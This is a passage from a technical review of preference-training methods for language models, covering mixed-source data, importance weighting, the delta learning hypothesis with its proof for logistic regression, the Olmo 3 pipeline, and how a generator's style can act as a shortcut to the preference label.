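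Li and Khashabi report that SimpleMix gains an average of 6.03 points over training on a single source, but that figure matches the results for the Tülu model alone. The same calculation gives 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 4.5 averaged over both models. SimpleMix still came first in all four columns. It also had the highest average on eight tests of knowledge and instruction-following, beating the next best method by between 0.35 and about 1 point.

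Mixing may help because it makes the data more varied. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same benefit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone by sampling at higher temperatures or asking it for a different answer each time. The AlpacaEval score fell from 26.9 at a temperature of 1 to 26.2 at a temperature of 3, and was 21.4 with the prompts for variety. However, the responses got worse as they got more varied, whereas UltraFeedback's responses raised both variety and quality. The experiment therefore shows only that variety doesn't make up for lower quality.

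Quality was also the best criterion for choosing which stored pairs to keep. Li and Khashabi trained the same model on 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by total reward, by reward gap, by how dissimilar the two responses were, or by how likely the model was to write them. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. This isn't conclusive evidence against choosing likely responses, because they measured likelihood as a sum over all tokens, which favours short responses. Combining the top 40% by reward with an equal number of self-generated pairs improved on ordinary SimpleMix.

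Such filtering could remove many pairs from stored datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, a separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. If an experiment keeps those labels for the stored pairs but uses a reward model to label the self-generated ones, the self-generated pairs gain an advantage unrelated to the source of the responses. Li and Khashabi, like Sun and colleagues, avoided this by relabelling the stored pairs.

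Djuhera and colleagues also trained several models on each dataset with identical settings. The Tülu 3 preference data, part of which came from a Llama-based Tülu checkpoint, gave the best average over 14 tests for both a Llama model (a gain of 3.9 points) and a Qwen model (3.0 points). Since the checkpoint's responses are close to on-policy only for the Llama model, most of the dataset's benefit probably has other causes, such as its prompts. A filtered mixture of all five datasets, 30% smaller than Tülu's, scored even higher on the main benchmarks.

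### Giving likely pairs more weight

Instead of generating new responses, a developer can keep the stored pairs and count some of them more than others. The idea comes from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. To find the average of some quantity *f* over responses from the trained model π, using responses from a generator μ, each sample gets a weight:

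$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

If the generator writes response A 10% of the time and response B 90%, while the model being trained would write A 60% of the time and B 40%, then A gets a weight of 6 and B a weight of 0.44. The weighted data then look as if the model being trained had written them.

This is hard to do exactly for preference data because developers often don't know μ, and the ratio for a response of several hundred tokens can be extremely large or small. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops μ and averages over tokens. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on how likely the current model is to write the two responses. The consistency weight in InCo-DPO comes from this method. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*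 (2026), which describes WPO for speech models, explains that training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss just by making the pairs less likely.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when the responses come from the SFT model, the right weight is the current model's probability divided by the SFT model's. WPO drops the denominator, μ, which is correct only if the SFT model gives every response the same probability. In the example with A and B, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would leave A with 14% of the total instead of the 60% it should have, so the weighted data would still mostly reflect the generator. WPO nevertheless consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments, so it seems to work as a rule of thumb even though it isn't the correction it was meant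 to be.

Mixing sources doesn't always work. Wang, Li and colleagues ran WPO in its recommended form, with four responses from the trained model and one from Qwen for each prompt. Gemma did well, scoring 72.3 on AlpacaEval and 59.8 on Arena-Hard. Llama-3 scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval and 16.4 on Arena-Hard, where it had scored higher before any preference training. Using InCo-DPO's responses with WPO raised Llama-3's Arena-Hard score to 26.7 but its AlpacaEval score only to 37.4. Both are still far below its scores with InCo-DPO's responses and plain DPO, so Qwen's response can explain only part of the failure. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that WPO makes Llama-3 forget earlier training, but they didn't test this.

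WPO helped most where the mismatch was large. Training on Gemma's rewritten versions of Qwen's responses had given no benefit with plain DPO, but with WPO it produced an AlpacaEval score of 75.7, which was 7.3 points higher than with DPO and the highest of any run in the study. On Arena-Hard, however, it produced a score of 61.0, below the 63.7 for InCo-DPO with the same loss. Weighting can't add information about responses missing from the data, and it gives the lowest weight to the responses least like the model's own, which may include the best ones.

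### Moving the model towards the data

The original DPO paper suggested running SFT before DPO on preference pairs the model didn't generate. This step adapts the model to the existing responses by training it to imitate the chosen ones. The resulting checkpoint normally also becomes the reference model for DPO.

Yu and colleagues trained their Qwen image model on MMPR, a preference dataset that other researchers had gathered for a different model family, InternVL. They compared DPO alone, DPO with an SFT term added to the loss, and SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO. DPO alone converged slowly. With the added SFT term, the loss fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again, which they interpret as the model learning the format of the responses first and the preferences later. SFT followed by DPO was the most stable, with the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at telling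 chosen from rejected responses.

This ablation measured only the loss and that accuracy. Neither shows that the model's answers improved, since a model can classify responses well but generate poor ones, as Tang and colleagues' offline models did. The third run also had an extra round of training on the chosen responses and measured its implicit rewards from a different reference model, so its loss isn't directly comparable with the others. Yu and colleagues call the procedure an approximation to on-policy training, but SFT on another family's responses mainly makes those responses more likely and doesn't add any of the model's own mistakes to the data.

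In the same study, an SFT term made results worse in most task areas, but not in counting. The base model tended to state a total before counting the objects, and imitating good responses corrected the order. SFT may therefore help most when the model has a specific bad habit that the chosen responses lack.

DPO may also undo part of what SFT has taught. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on pairs of human-written responses. DPO moved the model's own output closer to human responses in three of four settings when it started from the unchanged checkpoint, but farther from them in all four when the model had first gone through SFT on responses from the same pool. From both starting points, the human responses also became less likely under the model, even as DPO widened the margin between the preferred and rejected ones. After SFT the model already resembles its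 data, and a loss that rewards only the difference between two responses does nothing to preserve that resemblance.

Whether doing SFT first is worthwhile seems to depend on the model and the data. Ren and Sutherland, who included the rejected responses in the SFT stage, had more success with it than Mouiche and Bahi. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which compares several preference-training methods, treats it as a setting to tune. The paper tests each method with and without SFT on the chosen responses, using three datasets: the stored one and two sets of pairs that the starting model had written. It then compares the methods using whichever of the six combinations worked best for each.

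## Improving a model with pairs written by weaker models

SFT on weak responses makes a model write worse, but DPO on pairs of weak responses can still improve it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a filtered copy of UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B, and left 14 models, the best of which was Vicuna-33B. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged each model's scores over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and chat.

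| Training on the filtered data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT and DPO used the same chosen responses, so DPO presumably did better because it also compared them with the rejected ones. But GPT-4's scores determined which response was chosen, so the data still depended on strong supervision.

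### The hypothesis

Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the utility of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, meaning whatever the developer wants more of, and let *M* be the model to improve. According to the delta learning hypothesis, there exist natural preference pairs, with μ(*x*, *y_w*) > μ(*x*, *y_l*), for which two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the chosen response is no higher than *M*'s current capability, so SFT on that response hurts *M* or at best doesn't help.
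2. Preference training on the pair improves *M* beyond μ(*x*, *y_w*).

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one good example would confirm it, and failed attempts could not refute it, however many there were. A developer also needs to know how common these pairs are and how to recognise them. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the responses come from the model being trained, a smaller related model or an unrelated model.

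### Two controlled tests

In their first test, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on those responses using prompts that asked only for "bolded sections".

| Training data | Sections per response after training |
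|---|---|
| (none) | 5.9 |
| SFT on 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Before training, the model averaged 5.9 sections per response. SFT on responses with three sections lowered that count, but DPO training that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more sections rather than exactly three, and the DPO loss set no limit on the number. In one response after DPO training, it put almost every word in bold, which is a huge improvement by the chosen definition of utility but makes the response barely readable.

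SFT on nine-section responses also overshot its target, reaching 24.6 sections, which imitation can't explain. Something other than the contrast between the two responses may therefore have caused some of the overshoot with DPO.

The trained model wrote both responses in these pairs, but from a stricter prompt than the one used in training. Of all the pairs in the study, these are the closest to self-generated.

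The second test used mixed-source pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model's response was always labeled as the better one. The 8B model then trained on these pairs, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

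The results are in the order the hypothesis predicts, but a gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be partly chance. The largest improvement was 1.8 points, on an instruction-following test, while the score on one reasoning test fell by 1.3 points.

### Replacing the Tülu 3 preference data

The gains were much larger when Geng and colleagues tried to replace the Tülu 3 preference data. A pool of models, some with 70B or more parameters, answered that dataset's 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring response for each prompt became the chosen one.

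The replacement kept the original prompts and starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Each pair contained a response from a small model, always labelled as chosen, and one from the next smaller model in its family, always labelled as rejected. Generating the data with the 3B and 1.5B Qwen 2.5 models took about 6% of the original computation.

The first column of figures gives the chosen writer's own average over 11 tests, and the others give Tülu's scores.

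| Preference data | Chosen writer's average | Tülu, GSM8K | Tülu, MATH | Tülu, AlpacaEval | Tülu, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

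The pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B worked as well as the original data. The 0.4-point lead means little, because both figures come from the best of several training runs. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses from Qwen 3B lower than those in the original dataset, with averages of 3.98 and 4.44 out of 5.

Qwen 3B's overall average is close to Tülu's, but its MATH score is 63.1, about twice Tülu's, so Tülu's gain on MATH may come from chosen responses that were better than its own. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 1.5B scores 9.8 points below Tülu on GSM8K and 5 points below it on AlpacaEval, yet these pairs raised Tülu's scores by 3.8 and 3.6 points.

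One pair shows the kind of difference a model can learn from. The prompt asks how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in a class takes one. Qwen 3B counts 24 pupils, a teacher and an aide, and answers 4. Qwen 1.5B leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail or shows its reasoning.

The smallest models also sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Responses from Qwen 0.5B average 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for Qwen 1.5B. Some of the improvement from training on that pair may come from learning to avoid repetition.

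The method also worked with different labels, a different loss and a different starting model. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, gave 62.4. Pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as its developers' own preference data did. But when the same two models write every pair, the label always corresponds to which model wrote the response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this source of bias.

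The large gains all came from models that had been through SFT but no preference training. Llama's Instruct models, which Meta had already trained further, gained 0.4 to 1.2 points from weak pairs. Similarly, in the previous section, models with little preference training benefited most from other models' responses.

#### A side effect on safety

Tülu's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, and to 87.3 after training on the original data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen pairs reduced this resistance because the preferred responses came from Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B.

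The Llama results don't fit that explanation. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, with scores of 80.5 and 74.4, yet training on their pairs lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 82.0. The results better fit another suggestion from Geng and colleagues, that the prompts, which all the datasets share, reduce safety whichever models answer them.

### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. They measured the quality delta by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

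Average performance rose with the delta up to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same trend, although its developers built it quite differently. Both that dataset and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B have deltas above that level, which may be why they gave such similar results.

Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse than before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

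Wrong labels may also have contributed, since the size rule is less reliable when the two models that wrote a pair are close in quality. But the 32B and 14B models are presumably close too, and training on their pairs did not lower Tülu's score.

The quality of the chosen response still mattered up to a point. Qwen 1.5B was the only chosen writer much weaker than Tülu, and its pairs helped less than their delta would predict. Once the chosen writer was about as good as Tülu, better writers added little. SFT behaved differently. It helped only when the writer was stronger than Tülu, and the gains kept growing with the writer's strength. Even so, the best DPO run with Qwen 3B's responses as the chosen ones gained more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. (Tülu had already been through SFT on responses from people and from GPT-4o, so more SFT may have had little left to teach it.)

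Pan and colleagues, who also started from a Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most. The two findings may be compatible. In both studies, quality mattered when the chosen responses were below Tülu's own level, and Pan and colleagues' lowest-quality chosen responses, the second-worst of five, could have been below it. Pan and colleagues also relied largely on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests.

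### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The task is to label points in *d*-dimensional space as 0 or 1. The points *x* follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the correct label is 1 if ⟨θ\*, *x*⟩ ≥ 0, where θ\* is a fixed vector of length 1. Each model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ\*:

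$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta,\theta^*)$$

The student θ₀ has cosine α₀. Two teachers, θ_w and θ_l, label every point, and θ_w is more accurate, so α_w > α_l. The student trains to prefer θ_w's label to θ_l's, whether or not θ_w's label is correct.

1. For a single point, the loss is −[log *p*(*y_w*|*x*) − log *p*(*y_l*|*x*)]. Its gradient is −(*y_w* − *y_l*)*x*, because the terms containing the student's own prediction cancel. If the teachers agree, the student doesn't change. If they disagree, the student moves along *x*, in the direction that favours the better teacher's label.
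2. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction *v* = θ_w/‖θ_w‖ − θ_l/‖θ_l‖, towards the better teacher and away from the worse one.
3. The part of *v* that lies along θ\* is α_w − α_l. This is positive however inaccurate both teachers are.
4. The rest of *v* comes from the teachers' errors and can turn the student away from θ\*. Training improves the student at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_w-\alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_v\rangle \;>\; 0$$

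   where *e*₀ and *e_v* are the parts of θ₀/‖θ₀‖ and *v* at right angles to θ\*. The first term is the useful signal. The second is positive when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's.

5. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. If the teachers' errors are random, the second term is therefore close to zero and κ is positive for most pairs of teachers.

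In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Noise in the training batches adds further conditions, but the theorem still guarantees an improvement with high probability if the learning rate is small enough and training stops at the right time.

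The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three models are at right angles to one another, training can raise the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2% at most. If training continues well past that peak, accuracy falls towards 57%, which is lower than either teacher's.

Larger gains are possible when the models share errors. Suppose the student and both teachers err in the same direction, and the less accurate models err more. Moving from the 60% teacher towards the 70% teacher then reduces the shared error, and moving the student in that direction can raise its accuracy to 100%. Two models of different sizes from one family might come close to this case. But if the better teacher shares the student's errors and the worse one doesn't, κ is negative and training makes the student worse.

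### The missing comparison with self-generated pairs

The guarantee for random teachers doesn't cover pairs that the student helps to write. If the student takes the place of the better teacher, as in the test with the two Llama siblings, the condition becomes

$$\kappa = \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_l\rangle - \alpha_l\,(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; 0$$

where *e_l* is the part of θ_l/‖θ_l‖ at right angles to θ\*. The student now moves directly away from the worse teacher. If their errors are unrelated, the first term is zero and training does harm, because the student also moves away from what that teacher gets right. The worse teacher has to share enough of the student's errors for training to help, which is plausible for a smaller sibling. If the student takes the place of both teachers, the two labels are always identical and nothing changes. A language model can give two different answers to one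 prompt, so the theorem has no direct bearing on self-generated pairs.

Geng and colleagues' Tülu experiments also didn't test self-generated pairs, for which Tülu-3-8B-SFT would write both responses and a judge would pick the better one. Their results show that a model can improve a great deal by training on pairs it didn't write, but self-generated pairs for the same prompts might have worked better still. In the closest comparison so far, by Li and Khashabi, a Tülu 3 SFT model scored about the same on AlpacaEval whether it trained on its own pairs or stored ones.

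The choice of β may have made it easier for Tülu to learn from text from other models. Geng and colleagues set β to 5 or 10, but divided each response's log ratio by its length. For a 700-token response, a β of 5 is roughly equivalent to a β of 0.007 in the ordinary loss. A low β lets the ideal model move further towards responses that the reference model would rarely write.

### Reasoning models

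In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. They used 16,500 maths problems, with solutions by s1-7B as the chosen responses and those by the smaller s1-3B as the rejected ones. s1-7B is weaker than Nemotron-8B at most maths, scoring 80.0 on MATH to Nemotron's 91.2, and they did not check whether its answers were correct.

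DPO on these pairs helped about as much as DPO on pairs written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one wrong. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved it.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected solutions and tried six models as the writer of the chosen ones, including Nemotron-8B itself. A judge model rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table gives the average rating gap between chosen and rejected solutions for three of these qualities. Step coherence means that each step follows from the one before, and signal-to-noise means that the solution contains little irrelevant text.

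| Chosen writer | Step coherence | Factuality | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B (the trained model) | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

Maths scores changed little as the model writing the chosen responses improved, possibly because Nemotron-8B was already good at maths. Scores on science and coding tests, which were outside the training data, rose steadily.

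The Nemotron-8B and s1-32B sets differ mainly in which model wrote the chosen responses. The same model wrote the rejected responses in both, and their gaps differ by no more than 0.04 on any of the five qualities. If a model learned much better from its own chosen responses, the Nemotron-8B set should have done better than the trend predicts. Lee and colleagues describe a steady rise and mention no such exception. This is mild evidence against a large advantage from training a model on its own chosen responses, but the sets don't test the case where the trained model also writes the rejected ones.

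#### Right and wrong answers

A second experiment tested whether the pairs help simply because the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong. Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses, and Lee and colleagues built pairs for each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B's score on the maths tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases. Pairs that favoured right answers over wrong ones gave the best result, but even pairs that favoured wrong answers over right ones helped.

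Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the reasoning rather than the final answer. Their result also raises a doubt about delta learning, because training a model to prefer a wrong solution to a right one should usually push it in the wrong direction. DPO on solutions from a related model might bring a small gain whatever the labels. A run with random labels would test this, but the experiment didn't include one. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which may have inflated the gains.

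They also trained on only the pairs from the s1-32B set with the largest gaps in quality. With 5,000 of these pairs, accuracy on hard maths problems stayed within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Selecting pairs by their gap in step coherence worked best overall, although the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were mostly the same as those with the largest gaps in overall strategy.

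### Combining several pairs of weak models

A student may learn different useful things from different model families. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tried to combine what it learns from several of them. Their method, Preference Delta Aggregation, trains a separate adapter on the data from each pair of writers, then merges the adapters into one. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. To merge the adapters, the method splits each one's update to the model's weights into factors, averages the factors separately and multiplies the results, whereas simple averaging would take the mean of the complete updates. Factors from different adapters can use different coordinates and partly cancel when averaged, so the method first rotates them to line them up.

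In the reasoning experiments, every pair of writers answered the same 7,473 school maths questions. The scores are averages over four tests of maths, science and general knowledge.

| Preference data | Qwen3-8B | Tülu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B over 1B | 73.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| All three, in one DPO run | 74.9 | 72.7 |
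| All three, adapters averaged | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| All three, adapters aligned and averaged | 79.3 | 77.0 |

The three sources ranked in the same order for both students. Tülu3-8B is built on a Llama model but gained least from the Llama pair, so sharing a model family with the student brought no visible advantage. The quality of the pair seems to have mattered more.

Absolute scores for Tülu3-8B should be treated with some caution. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 78.2 on MATH before any training, while Geng and colleagues measured 42.6 for the released Tülu-3-8B after its preference training. Differences in prompts or test questions probably don't explain the whole gap.

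The logistic regression example suggests one reason merging could help. Every pair of teachers contributes a useful component in the same direction, while unrelated errors partly cancel when averaged. With four independent pairs of teachers, the best accuracy the 80% student could reach would rise from 80.2% to about 80.8%. This effect can't explain everything in the table, because simply averaging the three adapters did worse than using the DeepSeek-R1 adapter alone.

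The method also worked for search agents, models that look up information in several steps before answering. With four pairs of writers, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 50.7 to 58.0, compared with 53.7 for the best single pair. Averaging the adapters without aligning them reached 56.9, so most of the benefit here came from combining them. Training on all four datasets at once gave only 52.8. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used ORPO, a different preference loss, for these runs because DPO had cut the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%.

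The single-pair results also show how much label noise a student can tolerate. Only about a fifth of the reasoning pairs had one correct and one incorrect response. In those pairs, the size rule favoured the correct response about two-thirds of the time. For search, it was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of cases.

#### Where a difference in size was not enough

Not every combination of a larger and a smaller model helped. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs from the 7B and 3B models of ZeroSearch, a method that trains search agents with a language model standing in for the search engine. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. A combination of two models from SSRL, another method that trains agents without a real search engine, failed in a similar way.

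Sun, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stand-in search engines made the task harder for one ZeroSearch model than for the other, so the models came to differ in ways unrelated to quality. They didn't test this explanation. In the theorem's terms, it would mean that the direction from the smaller model to the larger one contained little useful signal.

Pairs that raise the average score can still teach bad habits along with good ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B checked information in 57.2% of sampled searches and adapted its search to what it had found in 23.6%. After training on pairs from Search-R1, a family of models trained to search, it adapted its search in 88.9% but checked information in only 5.3%. Training on the Qwen3 pairs had the opposite effect, raising checking to 75.9% and lowering adaptation to 14.7%. Merging the adapters from the two training runs raised both above their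 original levels, with checking at 61.2% and adaptation at 56.7%.

### Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published training data, used delta learning in a full training pipeline. The checkpoint for their reasoning model had already been through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many of them written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3-32B made this checkpoint worse, even though Qwen3-32B outscored it on most tests. They took this as a sign that the model had learned nearly all it could by imitation.

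Ettinger and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B's responses as the chosen ones and paired them with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak model, to make the difference in quality as large as possible. They filtered out unsuitable chosen responses but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that mistakes there could make the contrast more useful. They used only two models partly because published reasoning was available from few open models, so they couldn't assemble a large pool like the one behind the Tülu 3 data.

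SFT on the chosen responses hurts the model while DPO on the pairs helps it, which is the main feature of the delta learning hypothesis. This case doesn't quite match the hypothesis, because the model that wrote the chosen responses was stronger than the model being trained. The table compares the reasoning models before and after DPO on these pairs.

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
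|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

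DPO helped most with hard maths, coding and chat, but both models became slightly worse at following precise instructions. The next stage, reinforcement learning, more than made up for that loss. It also worked better overall when it started from the DPO checkpoint rather than the SFT checkpoint.

DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the 7B model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. If DPO had only made the model's most common answers more frequent, this share should have changed little or even fallen. The training seems to have enabled the model to solve problems it had almost never solved before.

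For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added judge-labelled pairs from a wider pool of models, longer conversations, and measures to keep responses short. They found that the judged pairs and the delta learning pairs each added something the other lacked. DPO on this mixture raised the 7B model's MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3.

Qwen3-32B's responses may not have been very different from Olmo's own, because QwQ-32B, a model from the same developer, wrote many of Olmo's SFT examples. The large gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B also includes differences that nobody intended to teach. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic by the measure in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

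## Generator style as a shortcut to the preference label

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the chosen response is usually better, but it is also always in the same model's style. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and favouring one generator's style can widen it. If the larger generator writes the chosen responses and uses bold headings, and the smaller one doesn't use them, making bold headings more likely lowers the loss on most pairs, whether or not the larger generator's answers are better.

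A model's stylistic habits are easy to detect. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that identify with very high accuracy which model wrote a text. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced that accuracy, so much of the signal lies in word choice. Markdown formatting adds a moderate amount of signal.

A style shortcut can also limit what else the model learns from a pair. The DPO weight on a pair shrinks as the difference in implicit reward grows. If style alone brings that difference to 3, the weight falls to less than a tenth of its starting value, and the model then learns little about accuracy from that pair.

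### How well one habit predicts the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues give a formula for the size of the shortcut. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let *p_c* be the share of responses with the feature from the model that writes the chosen responses, and *p_r* the share from the model that writes the rejected ones. A simple rule guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. Its accuracy is

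$$\text{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and the brackets cover ties. If the rejected responses have the feature more often, the reversed rule picks the response without it, so in general the accuracy is one half plus half the absolute gap between the two rates.

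Suppose a larger model writes every chosen response and uses bulleted lists in 90% of them, while a smaller model writes every rejected response and uses lists in 20%. A simple rule picks the response with a list and guesses at random when both or neither have one. In 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs, only the chosen response has a list, so the rule is right. In another 26%, both or neither have one, and the guess is right in half of those. The rule is therefore correct 85% of the time without any information about quality.

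Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write their responses independently, but the formula also holds without this assumption. Correlation between the responses changes the number of ties but not the difference in number between the two kinds of untied pair.

Real generators differ in many habits at once. Three unrelated features, each found in 90% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, would identify the chosen response in about 97% of pairs. Overall rates can also hide a shortcut. If the larger model uses lists more often in maths and the smaller one uses them more often in coding, with gaps of 0.7 in opposite directions, the gap averages zero over equal numbers of maths and coding pairs. But the trained model sees the prompt, so it can learn one rule for maths and the opposite rule for coding, each 85% accurate.

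Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between them stays the same. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on human preferences, did find that reliance on style shrank with more data and larger models. At first, its model was right on only 57% of the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and this accuracy rose slowly during training. But such a correction needs many pairs that contradict the shortcut, and a fixed pair of generators may supply few.

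### When one model writes both responses

In self-generated pairs, the same model writes both responses in the same way, so *p_c* and *p_r* are equal before labelling and the generator gap is zero. A style can then predict the label only if the labeller favours it or if better answers tend to have it.

The labeller's bias can still be substantial. Suppose the trained model uses a list in half its responses, and a judge picks the response with a list 70% of the time when only one has it. Half the pairs have exactly one list, so predicting the label from this feature, and guessing on the other pairs, gives 60% accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025), which studies judges that favour models related to them, tested how much their judgments depend on surface features by having another model rewrite the responses. Removing the original style and format reduced the favouritism most.

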